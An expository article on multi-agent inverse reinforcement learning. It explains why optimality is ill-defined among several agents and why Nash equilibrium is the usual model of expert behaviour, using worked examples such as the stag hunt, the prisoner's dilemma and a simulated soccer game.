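# Defining Optimality for Several Agents in Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Nash Equilibrium as the Model of Expert Behaviour

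## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and what is a game with several equilibria?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from how it acts. An observer assumes that the agent chooses its actions well and looks for a reward function (a numerical score for each situation and action) that would make those choices the right ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL is useful when people can do a task but cannot easily write down the trade-offs they make. Driving is a common example, since few drivers could put a number on how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign.

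Optimality has a clear meaning for a single agent but no one standard definition for several agents acting together. Most researchers therefore assume that the observed agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. A game can have several Nash equilibria, some much better for everybody than others, and this causes many of the difficulties in multi-agent IRL.

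### One agent: rewards, policies and values

The usual model of a single agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $T(s'|s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less.

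A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that an agent following it receives:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\middle|\, s_0=s\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, for instance, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

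Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the reward function in this model with the observed agent's policy. The task is then to find the rewards under which that policy is optimal. Researchers call the observed agent the expert. The term describes the agent's role in the problem and does not imply that the agent gets a good outcome, which will matter once there are several experts.

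When the number of states is finite and the reward depends on the state alone, the rewards that fit have an exact description. Suppose the expert takes action $a_1$ in every state (relabelling the actions makes this true of any deterministic policy). Write $P_a$ for the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $R$ for the list of rewards, one per state. The expert's values then satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, which gives $V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. The proof in Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, turns on one observation: the agent collects $R(s)$ whichever action it takes in $s$, so actions differ only in where they lead. Action $a_1$ is therefore optimal exactly when it leads, from every state, to at least as much expected value as any other action $a$ does:

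$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0,$$

where the sign $\succeq$ means that every entry on the left is zero or more.

A small case shows how weak this condition is. A delivery cart moves between two stations, a dock and a yard. At either one it has two actions, "go to the dock" and "go to the yard", and both always succeed (going to the station where it already stands means staying put). The observer sees the cart choose the dock every time. Let $R_D$ and $R_Y$ be the rewards for being at the dock and at the yard. Under the observed policy the cart is at the dock from the next step onwards wherever it starts, so the value of the dock exceeds the value of the yard by exactly $R_D - R_Y$. The matrix condition shrinks to

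$$R_D \ge R_Y.$$

The cart's policy fits rewards of 1 for the dock and 0 for the yard, but it also fits 100 and 0, −3 and −7, or 5 and 5. The last pair fits because a constant reward makes every policy optimal. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about a reward of zero everywhere, which technically solves any IRL problem. Knowing the cart's policy perfectly rules out only half of the possible pairs, and further observation would not rule out any more.

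*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this degeneracy and breaks the tie by preferring, among the rewards that fit, those that separate the observed policy most sharply from its rivals. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the rule maximises the gap between the expert's action and the next best one. The size of the rewards is capped so that the gap cannot grow for ever, and a further penalty favours small rewards. For the cart, with rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, the largest gap comes from 1 for the dock and −1 for the yard. This is a sensible guess, but the cart's behaviour supports it no more than it supports 1 and 0, or 0.2 and 0.1.

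### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

Rewards are hard to pin down, and an observer who only wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment can often imitate the policy directly, which researchers call behaviour cloning. Inferring rewards is more useful when the environment changes, because a reward function can be optimised again in the new environment, while a policy only specifies what to do in the old one. Ng and Russell argued, in a line The Gradient quotes, that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

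Freihaut and Ramponi, in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a three-by-three grid where two agents each had a goal square to reach. They recorded the trained agents' behaviour, cloned it, and separately inferred rewards from it. In the original grid, cloning could do better while data were scarce. They then changed the grid. When a move upwards from certain squares worked only half the time, the cloned policies still performed reasonably. When an obstacle stood in the middle, one cloned agent never reached its goal, and policies computed from the inferred rewards did better, especially with more data. The grid is tiny, and the researchers still had to choose one reward function from the many that fitted, using a gap-maximising rule similar to Ng and Russell's. The result therefore supports inferring rewards with a good rule for choosing among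 them, rather than using any rewards that fit.

The cart example shows why the tie-breaker matters. If the dock starts charging 5 for every step the cart spends there, inferred rewards of 1 for the dock and 0 for the yard make the dock worth −4 a step, so the cart should move to the yard. With rewards of 100 and 0, it should stay at the dock. Both reward functions explain the original behaviour perfectly, but they give opposite predictions once the charge applies. Rewards of 5 and 5 also predict a move to the yard, but this reward function could not have predicted the original behaviour, because it made both stations equally good.

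A more modest aim than recovering the true rewards is to perform about as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function. The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) finds a policy that does this in a small number of iterations, though it may never recover the reward function. Inferring what an agent wants is therefore a different goal from performing as well as it does, and a method can achieve one without the other.

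### Several agents: games and equilibria

The simplest model of interaction is the normal-form game. All players choose one action each at the same time, and a table gives every player's payoff for every combination of actions. A player's strategy is pure if it picks one action for certain and mixed if it randomises between two or more. Players randomise independently, so the probability of a combination of actions is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions.

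A Markov game is played over time and, like a Markov decision process, has states and a discount factor, but each of the $n$ players has its own actions and its own reward function $R^i(s,a^1,\dots,a^n)$. The rewards and the next state depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the players' actions. Each player's strategy is again a policy. A normal-form game is the special case with a single step and no state, as Fu and colleagues point out, so most of what holds for Markov games can be illustrated with a payoff table.

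Because everyone's actions affect everyone's rewards, player $i$'s value depends on all the players' policies. It is usually written $V^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})$, where $\pi^i$ is player $i$'s policy and $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the others. If $\pi^{-i}$ is fixed, the other players become part of the environment, and player $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose rewards and transition probabilities are averaged over what the others might do. This is player $i$'s induced decision problem, and an optimal policy in it is a best response to $\pi^{-i}$.

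A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Written as an inequality, $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$V^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i}) \ge V^i(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \tilde\pi^i.$$

Freihaut and Ramponi require this to hold from every state. Fu and colleagues measure value from the game's starting distribution and allow a slack of $\varepsilon$, so in an approximate equilibrium no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. In both versions, the inequality compares $\pi$ only with what happens when one player changes policy and the others keep theirs, not with what two players could achieve by changing together.

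### The stag hunt

The stag hunt is a standard game in which that omission matters. Two hunters each decide, without consulting the other, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both of them. A hunter can catch a hare alone, but it is a smaller prize, worth slightly more when the other hunter is not also after hares. In the table, the first number in each pair is hunter 1's payoff and the second is hunter 2's.

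| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter 1: Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If a hunter's partner hunts stag, Stag yields 4 and Hare yields 3, so the best response is Stag. If the partner hunts hare, Stag yields 0 and Hare yields 2, so the best response is Hare. The same holds for both hunters, so Stag–Stag and Hare–Hare are both pure-strategy Nash equilibria. The two mismatched outcomes are not, because either hunter would gain by switching to match the other.

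There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Suppose hunter 2 plays Stag with probability $q$. Hunter 1 then expects $4q$ from Stag and $3q + 2(1-q) = 2 + q$ from Hare. Stag is better when $q$ is above 2/3 and Hare is better when it is below. A hunter is willing to randomise only when both actions pay the same, which requires

$$4q = 2 + q, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

By symmetry, hunter 1 must also play Stag with probability 2/3. A hunter can randomise in equilibrium only if the other plays Stag with exactly this probability, so there are no other equilibria. Each hunter's expected payoff is $4 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{8}{3}$, about 2.67.

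| Equilibrium | Probability that each hunter plays Stag | Value to each hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Stag–Stag | 1 | 4 |
| Mixed | 2/3 | 8/3 |
| Hare–Hare | 0 | 2 |

In the mixed equilibrium, both hunters go for the stag 4/9 of the time, both go for hares 1/9 of the time, and in the remaining 4/9 one hunter waits for a stag alone and gets nothing. When a hunter's partner chooses Stag with probability 2/3, Stag and Hare are both worth 8/3 to that hunter. Each hunter's induced decision problem therefore has a constant reward, the same degenerate case that made every policy optimal for the cart. Neither hunter has a reason of its own to choose Stag two times in three, but the equilibrium holds because each hunter's mixture keeps the other indifferent.

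If the hunters meet every day, the table becomes a Markov game with one state. Playing the same equilibrium each day is still an equilibrium, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the values are ten times as large: 40 for Stag–Stag, about 26.7 for the mixed equilibrium and 20 for Hare–Hare. The gap between the best and worst equilibria grows from 2 to 20, and keeps growing as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Two hunters who have settled on Hare–Hare are experts in the technical sense because each is responding perfectly to the other, even though each gets only half of what they would get if both hunted stag.

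## Why does "optimal" lose its meaning when several agents act?

For a single agent, each state $s$ has one optimal value, $V^*(s)$. Optimal policies can behave differently, but they all achieve this value in every state, because a policy with a lower value anywhere would not be optimal. An observer can therefore test a policy $\pi$ by the gap $V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)$, which is zero in every state if $\pi$ is optimal and positive somewhere if it is not. If the delivery cart earns 1 a step at the dock and 0 at the yard, with $\gamma=0.9$, staying at the dock is worth 10. Moving to the yard and staying there is worth 1, so the gap at the dock is 9. Single-agent IRL theory measures error by gaps of this kind, but Freihaut and Ramponi point out that these measures do not carry over directly to games, because different Nash equilibria can have different values.

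The argument for a shared value breaks down at one step. Let $\pi$ and $\sigma$ be two Nash equilibria of the same game. The definition gives player $i$ two inequalities:

$$V^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i}) \ge V^i(\sigma^i,\pi^{-i}), \qquad V^i(\sigma^i,\sigma^{-i}) \ge V^i(\pi^i,\sigma^{-i}).$$

Each inequality compares two policies against the same partners, so neither compares the value of $\pi$ with the value of $\sigma$. If $\pi$ is Stag–Stag and $\sigma$ is Hare–Hare, the inequalities are $4 \ge 3$ and $2 \ge 0$. Both are true even though $\pi$ and $\sigma$ have different values, 4 and 2.

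### No policy is best against everyone

Whether Hare is optimal depends on what the partner does, because a hunter does best by matching the partner. A hunter who earns 2 in Hare–Hare gets 2 less than the best payoff in the table, but could not have earned more against a partner who plays Hare. Fu and colleagues therefore call optimality "not well-defined" when each agent has its own reward function.

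Which of two players is better can depend on the opponent, as an early experiment shows. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman trained players for a simplified soccer game, in which two players move on a four-by-five grid and score by carrying the ball into a goal. A player trained with Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that ignores the opponent's choice of action, won 76.3% of its completed games against a hand-written opponent. A player trained with minimax-Q, a variant that plans for the worst the opponent can do, won only 53.7%. Littman then held each player's policy fixed and trained a new challenger to beat it. The Q-learning player won none of its games against its challenger, while the minimax-Q player won 37.5%.

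### Holding the other agents still

Optimality regains its meaning in a player's induced decision problem, where the other agents' policies stay fixed. For player $i$, the averaged transition probabilities and rewards are:

$$T^{\pi^{-i}}(s'|s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}}\Big(\prod_{j\ne i}\pi^j(a^j|s)\Big)\,T(s'|s,a^i,a^{-i}),$$

$$R^{\pi^{-i}}(s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}}\Big(\prod_{j\ne i}\pi^j(a^j|s)\Big)\,R^i(s,a^i,a^{-i}).$$

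Here $a^{-i}$ runs over every combination of actions the others could take, and the product in brackets is the probability of that combination. For a hunter whose partner plays Stag nine times in ten, the average reward is 3.6 for Stag and 2.9 for Hare, so Stag is optimal in the ordinary sense.

Transition probabilities average in the same way. Suppose that in soccer the ball changes hands with probability 0.6 whenever both players land on the same square. If the defender moves to the square in front of the goal half the time, an attacker who moves there loses the ball with probability $0.5\times0.6=0.3$. In the attacker's induced problem, this probability is fixed. But if the defender notices the attacker's habit and goes there every time, the probability rises to 0.6, and the old induced problem is no longer accurate.

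Reactions of this sort can make a sensible agent look foolish, or give an observer the wrong idea of its rewards. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, illustrate the difficulty with a game that the same two players repeat:

| | Column player: Left | Column player: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Row player: Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

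In a single round, Down is better for the row player whatever the column player does. But if the row player keeps playing Down, an attentive column player will settle on Left, and the row player will get 2 a round. If the row player keeps playing Up, the column player may settle on Right, and the row player will get 3 a round. The row player can therefore teach the column player to do something that suits them both by repeating the action that looks worse in a single round.

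Suppose an observer watches a long run of Up–Right and assumes that the column player always plays Right, whatever the row player does. To explain the row player's behaviour, the observer has to conclude that the row player's payoff against Right is at least as high for Up as for Down, when it is actually 3 for Up and 4 for Down.

The observer can avoid this mistake by modelling how the column player responds. Suppose it plays Right after the row player plays Up, and Left after Down. If the state records the row player's last action, the column player again has a fixed policy, even though its actions vary. With $\gamma=0.9$ and Right as the column player's next action, playing Up for ever is worth 30, while switching to Down for good is worth $4+0.9\times20=22$, so Up is optimal in the induced problem. The other player's rule has to stay fixed, and the observer has to know what information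 it uses. A player that is still learning may change its rule.

Sometimes the simplification is harmless. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for General-sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) gives the example of a stock market with many traders, whose activities largely cancel out, so any one trader can reasonably model the rest as a random process. If a few large traders dominate the market, each has to consider how the others might respond, and an observer who ignores this is using the wrong model.

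### Four possible replacements

If an observer cannot define expert behaviour as "the policy with the highest value", they need another standard. Four obvious candidates lead to different answers in the stag hunt.

| Standard | Behaviour that meets it | Value to each hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total payoff | Stag–Stag | 4 |
| Pareto efficiency | Stag–Stag | 4 |
| Best guaranteed payoff | Hare–Hare | 2 |
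| Mutual best response | Stag–Stag, the mixed equilibrium or Hare–Hare | 4, 8/3 or 2 |

**Highest total payoff** treats the group as though it were one agent. An observer who assumes it and sees Hare–Hare must infer that two hunters after hares get at least as much in total as two after a stag, when they actually get half as much. The assumption requires the hunters to coordinate as well as to care about each other's payoffs. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) models an agent that adds other agents' rewards to its own with a weight $\lambda$. If $\lambda=1$ in the stag hunt, each hunter cares about the other as much as about itself, so both want the highest total. The total is 8 for Stag–Stag, 4 for Hare–Hare and 3 for a mismatch. If only one hunter switches from hare to stag, the total falls from 4 to 3, so even these two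 could stay stuck at Hare–Hare.

It also requires that different agents' payoffs can be added up. In *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) explain that if $u$ represents an agent's preferences, so does $au+b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. In the Up–Down game, Up–Right has the highest total, 5 against 4 for Down–Right. If the row player's payoffs are multiplied by three, the totals become 11 and 12, so Down–Right now has the higher total even though the row player's preferences have not changed. This is especially awkward for IRL, because the observer sees only the agents' behaviour, and the units of their payoffs can't be inferred from it.

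**Pareto efficiency** does not require adding the agents' rewards together. *Pareto Optimality*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, defines an outcome as efficient if no other outcome is at least as good for every agent and strictly better for at least one. In the stag hunt, only Stag–Stag is efficient. But the standard still assumes that agents will escape an arrangement that is bad for all of them, and it often allows several outcomes, such as both Up–Right and Down–Right in the Up–Down game. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, every outcome is efficient, so the standard could not distinguish a good soccer player from a bad one.

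**Best guaranteed payoff** is the standard Littman used for soccer, which judges a policy by its payoff against the opponent that is worst for it. Hunting hare guarantees a hunter 2. Hunting stag with probability $p$ guarantees only $2-2p$, because the partner might hunt hare, so the safest choice is never to hunt stag. This standard makes sense if the partner is out to cause harm. In the stag hunt, though, a partner who abandons a stag-hunting companion lowers their own payoff from 4 to 3.

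In a two-player zero-sum game such fear is reasonable, and here the single optimal value returns. Let $V$ be player 1's value, which player 2 wants to make as small as possible, and take any two equilibria $\pi$ and $\sigma$. Then

$$V(\pi^1,\pi^2)\ge V(\sigma^1,\pi^2)\ge V(\sigma^1,\sigma^2).$$

The first step holds because player 1 cannot gain by leaving $\pi$, and the second because player 2 cannot gain by leaving $\sigma$. Swapping $\pi$ and $\sigma$ gives the opposite inequality, so the values are equal. The second step fails in the stag hunt because the hunters' interests are not opposed.

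**Mutual best response**, or Nash equilibrium, assumes that each agent responds as well as it can to what the others actually do. It doesn't require goodwill, hostility or a common plan, which is much of its appeal as a general-purpose assumption. Its drawback is that three kinds of behaviour in the stag hunt satisfy it, each with a different value.

None of these standards is correct for every group. Lin, Adams and Beling developed separate inference methods for five assumptions about the players, such as that they maximise their total payoff or play a particular kind of equilibrium. They note that an observer must know or assume which standard the players follow before posing the inverse problem.

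### A central controller for traffic lights

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2010) takes the first of these approaches. It assumes that a central controller chooses every agent's actions to maximise a weighted sum of the agents' rewards. This sum is a single number, so "optimal" keeps its single-agent meaning. The resulting condition on the rewards is close to Ng and Russell's matrix inequality, but it uses the weighted sum instead of one agent's reward and the average reward per step instead of the discounted sum.

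Their main test had four traffic signals, two of them near a highway. Each signal had four settings and registered low, medium or high traffic for each, which makes $3^4=81$ states per signal and about 43 million for the four together, too many to handle at once. Natarajan and colleagues gave the signals equal weights and assumed that the states could be separated, which let them split the problem into one calculation per signal. The experts were hand-written lists of rules, such as giving a particular direction the green light whenever its traffic was heavy. Over time, the number of waiting vehicles rose sharply under these rules but stayed nearly constant under the controller that learned from them.

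The traffic test cannot establish that the method learned the correct rewards, although the researchers concluded that it had. Nobody had derived the rules from a reward function, so there were no true rewards to compare with the learned ones. The inference also assumed that the rules were optimal, and if they had been, no controller could have scored higher on the rewards they were supposedly maximising. A small grid test in a shorter paper of the same title supports the claim better. Natarajan and colleagues had a hand-coded controller steer agents to the centre of a five-by-five grid, and the values they recovered peaked there. Both tests had or assumed a controller. Lin, Adams and Beling object that the approach does not deal with agents who interfere with one another.

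### Does single-agent inference do well enough?

In *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) tested whether single-agent IRL could recover rewards in a game. They reasoned that if it could, there would be little point in developing anything more complicated. They used a version of Littman's soccer game with 800 states, one for each combination of the two players' positions and possession of the ball. The players, A and B, followed minimax policies, and the observer knew both policies completely. The task was to recover A's rewards.

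The single-agent method treated B as part of the environment and inferred A's averaged reward, as in the induced decision problem. The multi-agent method inferred a reward for each combination of both players' actions and required that neither player could gain by deviating. This gave it more evidence, because B's reward is the negative of A's, so B's choices also carry information about what A wants. For example, a square that B guards is probably one from which A can score.

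Both methods started from the same prior guess about the rewards and looked for the rewards closest to it that fitted the behaviour. In the harder version of the game, players could also shoot from a distance, and their chance of scoring depended on their position. A weak guess gave A 0.8 points for having the ball and −0.8 when B had it. An intermediate guess placed the goals somewhere along the correct edges of the field. A strong guess placed the goals in the right squares and left out only the chance of scoring from each position.

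To compare the results, Lin, Beling and Cogill let A plan with the single-agent rewards and B with the multi-agent rewards, and simulated 5,000 rounds. They repeated this with different probabilities that the ball would change hands in a collision. Evenly matched players would each win about half of the decisive games. B's share was far higher:

| Prior guess | Ball never changes hands | Probability 0.6 | Ball always changes hands |
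|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Intermediate | 77.13% | 63.23% | 62.30% |
| Strong | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Part of A's handicap probably came from averaging the reward over B's actions. When B has the ball, A's loss depends on whether B shoots, but the averaged reward is the same either way. Lin, Beling and Cogill also suggest that single-agent IRL works poorly with mixed strategies, which good play in such games often requires.

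The result is strong evidence against the single-agent shortcut in this game, but the size of the advantage is hard to interpret. The advantage is smallest with the intermediate guess and total with both the worse and the better guess, and the researchers do not explain why. The multi-agent method also benefited from the correct assumption that the players were following minimax policies. Because soccer is a zero-sum game, all its equilibria have the same value, so the observer never had to work out which one the players had reached.

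## Why assume that the observed agents play a Nash equilibrium?

Freihaut and Ramponi note that Nash equilibrium is the most common model of expert behaviour in multi-agent IRL. One reason is that it generalises single-agent optimality. With only one agent there are no other policies to hold fixed, so the equilibrium condition becomes $V(\pi)\ge V(\tilde\pi)$ for every alternative policy $\tilde\pi$, which is ordinary optimality. Highest total payoff, Pareto efficiency and best guaranteed payoff also reduce to optimality with one agent, so this alone does not settle the choice. Unlike under these alternatives, each player in a Nash equilibrium still solves an ordinary decision problem with the others' policies held fixed, so an observer can reuse single-agent methods one player at a time.

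An observer also needs a standard that some behaviour can meet. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. For example, suppose a soccer attacker goes left or right and the defender tries to guess which. For any fixed pair of choices, one of them would rather switch, so the only equilibrium is mixed. In 1964 Arlington Fink extended the result to discounted Markov games with finitely many states and actions, which always have an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state.

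Stricter standards don't come with this guarantee. Lin, Adams and Beling revised their paper on five assumptions about the players as *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2018), which also considers coordination equilibria, where every player gets its highest possible payoff. Stag–Stag is one, but the game between the attacker and the defender has none, so an observer who assumed they were playing one would be wrong.

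### From observed play to linear inequalities

The assumption is practical because, when the policies are known, the equilibrium condition becomes a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. Each inequality involves only sums of rewards multiplied by known numbers, and standard software can handle thousands of these inequalities at once.

The derivation in Lin, Adams and Beling resembles the one for a single agent. Let $R^i$ be the list of player $i$'s rewards, one for every state and joint action, and let $P$ be the table of transition probabilities. Let $B_\pi$ be the table that averages over the players' actions in each state under the observed policies $\pi$, and $G_\pi$ the resulting transition probabilities from state to state. Player $i$'s values are then

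$$V^i=(I-\gamma G_\pi)^{-1}B_\pi R^i.$$

The value to player $i$ of starting with a particular joint action and following $\pi$ afterwards is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q^i=R^i+\gamma PV^i=D_\pi R^i,\qquad D_\pi=I+\gamma P(I-\gamma G_\pi)^{-1}B_\pi.$$

Now suppose that player $i$ takes action $a^i$ for certain while the others keep to their policies, and write $B_{\pi|a^i}$ for the new averages. The observed policies are a Nash equilibrium exactly when

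$$(B_\pi-B_{\pi|a^i})\,D_\pi R^i\succeq 0\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } a^i.$$

Checking one changed action at a time is enough, because a policy in a Markov decision process is optimal if no single change of action can improve it. If an observer of the stag hunt sees both hunters choose Hare, each hunter's choice gives one informative inequality, which is that the reward for Hare must be at least as high as the reward for Stag when the other hunter chooses Hare. The soccer game, with 800 states and up to six actions per player, gives at most 9,600 inequalities.

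### Early uses of the assumption

The assumption came from ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, where Hu and Wellman adopted Nash equilibrium in 1998. According to Lin, Adams and Beling, Reddy and colleagues brought it into IRL in 2012, for games in which no player's rewards depend on the others' actions. In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (2014), Lin, Beling and Cogill developed it for two players with opposed interests, building on their paper from the previous year.

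Many rewards satisfy the inequalities, so Lin and colleagues chose the ones closest to a prior guess, as they did in their comparison with single-agent IRL. They measured closeness using the guess's covariance matrix, which describes which rewards the observer expects to vary together.

They used the soccer game with shooting and the same weak, intermediate and strong guesses, but this time also varied the covariance matrix. One version treated all the rewards as independent, while the other linked rewards that ought to be equal, for example because a player's chance of scoring depends only on where that player stands. A new player, C, then planned with the inferred rewards and played 10,000 rounds against B, who knew the true ones. The ball changed hands in 40% of collisions, compared with 60% in the observed games. The table gives C's share of the decisive games.

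| Guess at the rewards | Rewards independent | Related rewards linked |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.00% | 49.58% |
| Intermediate | 37.62% | 49.70% |
| Strong | 37.63% | 49.16% |

With the weak guess and independent rewards, C won less often than a player who moved at random (22.78%), even though C's rewards were consistent with everything the observer had seen. When the rewards were linked, C played almost as well as B, however poor the guess was. The equilibrium assumption gave the observer valid constraints, but they were of little use without some knowledge of how soccer works.

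### What would the players have to know?

Rational players need not be in equilibrium. Suppose hunter 1 is 90% sure that hunter 2 will hunt stag, so he hunts stag, while hunter 2 is sure that hunter 1 will hunt hare, so he hunts hare. Both choose sensibly given their beliefs, but Stag–Hare is not an equilibrium. An observer who assumed it was an equilibrium would wrongly infer that when one hunter hunts hare, the other gets at least as much from Stag as from Hare. He actually gets 0 from Stag and 2 from Hare.

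The simplest result in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) is that if every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then the players' choices are a Nash equilibrium. This follows directly from the definition, since a rational player who knows the others' choices picks a best response to them. Players don't need to know each other's payoffs. But players who choose at the same time can know each other's choices only if something, such as a custom or a long history together, has made those choices predictable.

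Their next result assumes that players know each other's beliefs rather than each other's choices. A player's conjecture is the probabilities it assigns to the others' possible actions. In a two-player game, if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose hunter 2 thinks that hunter 1 might hunt stag. Hunter 2 knows hunter 1's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that hunter 1 is rational, so Stag must be a best response to hunter 1's conjecture. The same reasoning applies to every action that either hunter thinks the other might take. In the Stag–Hare example, hunter 2 cannot have known hunter 1's conjecture, because it would then have expected hunter 1 to hunt stag.

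Games with three or more players need stronger conditions, partly because two players may disagree about what a third will do. Aumann and Brandenburger add a common prior, meaning that the players' beliefs differ only because they have received different information. They also require the conjectures to be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. They give examples in which the conclusion fails when one of the conditions is missing.

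These results pose two problems for IRL. First, the results about conjectures require the players to know each other's payoffs, which the observer is trying to find out. In their comparison of single-agent and multi-agent methods, Lin and colleagues assume that each player knows the other's rewards perfectly. That is reasonable in soccer, where everybody knows what a goal is worth, but less so among rival traders. Second, the observer sees the players' actions but not their beliefs, and an equilibrium in conjectures need not show up in those actions. If each hunter believes that the other will hunt stag with probability 2/3, both are indifferent between stag and hare, and both might hunt hare.

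However, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Aumann and Brandenburger point out that players can "blunder into" an equilibrium without knowing much. For IRL this is often the more plausible explanation. Drivers who share a road every day, or programs trained against one another, can settle into mutual best responses by trial and error without learning each other's rewards. This justifies the equilibrium assumption only if the agents have finished learning before the observer starts watching.

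### Is an equilibrium self-enforcing?

Another common argument is that Nash equilibria are self-enforcing. If players agree on an equilibrium and each expects the others to keep to it, nobody has a reason to break the agreement. If the hunters agreed on Stag–Hare, by contrast, both would have a reason to break the agreement.

Robert Aumann challenged this argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In the stag hunt, for example, a hunter who secretly intends to hunt hare gets 3 if the partner goes after the stag and only 2 if the partner also hunts hare. That hunter would therefore propose hunting the stag, just as an honest one would. The agreement thus "conveys no information about what the players will do", in Aumann's words, a claim that *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility* set out to test. Supporting Aumann's argument, experiments by Clark, Kay and Sefton in *When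 are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (2001) found that agreements to play an equilibrium were fragile when players strictly preferred their opponent to choose one action over another.

Mutual best response explains why players stay at an equilibrium they already expect, but not why they came to expect it. This gap matters less for IRL than for predicting how players will act when they first meet, because an observer who has watched the same behaviour for a long time can reasonably suppose that the players have noticed it too.

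### Stable does not mean successful

In the stag hunt, hunters who settle on Hare–Hare miss a better equilibrium, but the prisoner's dilemma has no better equilibrium for the players to reach. The police question two suspects separately, and each can keep quiet or confess. In each pair of payoffs, the first number is suspect 1's, and higher numbers are better.

| | Suspect 2: Quiet | Suspect 2: Confess |
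|---|---|---|
| **Suspect 1: Quiet** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Suspect 1: Confess** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other suspect does, each suspect gets 1 more by confessing than by keeping quiet. Confess–Confess is therefore the only equilibrium, and each suspect gets 1, though both would have got 3 by keeping quiet. Like the hunters at Hare–Hare, the suspects are experts only in the technical sense that they play a Nash equilibrium.

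An observer who assumes Nash equilibrium correctly infers from this behaviour that, against a suspect who confesses, confessing gives at least as high a payoff as keeping quiet ($1\ge0$). An observer who assumed that the suspects were maximising their total payoff would misinterpret the behaviour, as with Hare–Hare. Bad outcomes are therefore no objection to the Nash assumption, but they do mean that a designer should not treat the observed behaviour as a target merely because the observer called it expert.

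The assumption can mislead when people do better than the equilibrium. Suppose both suspects keep quiet. The observer must infer that, against a quiet partner, keeping quiet is worth at least as much as confessing, although the table gives 3 for keeping quiet and 4 for confessing. This may be accurate if the suspects care about each other. With the altruism weight $\lambda$ that Villin and Dimitrakakis use, keeping quiet is worth $3+3\lambda$ and confessing is worth 4, so Quiet–Quiet is an equilibrium once $\lambda$ reaches 1/3. But if the suspects are selfish and keep quiet only because they fear retaliation next time, the observer has mistaken a long-term strategy for a preference.

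### Hard to find, easy to check

Knowing that an equilibrium exists does not make it easy to find. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved, in work published in 2009, that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution because a path with a start must also have an end. In these problems, a huge number of points are joined by one-way arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, so the arrows form separate paths and loops. The task is to find an end, given the start of one path. Following the arrows works, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem's description.

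Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve every other problem in the class PPAD quickly. Computer scientists generally doubt that such a method exists. With three or more players, the result concerns approximate equilibria, because exact ones can involve irrational probabilities. Lin, Adams and Beling call the task NP-hard, but that term applies to a different problem, such as deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with at least a certain total payoff. A game may have no such equilibrium, even though it always has some equilibrium.

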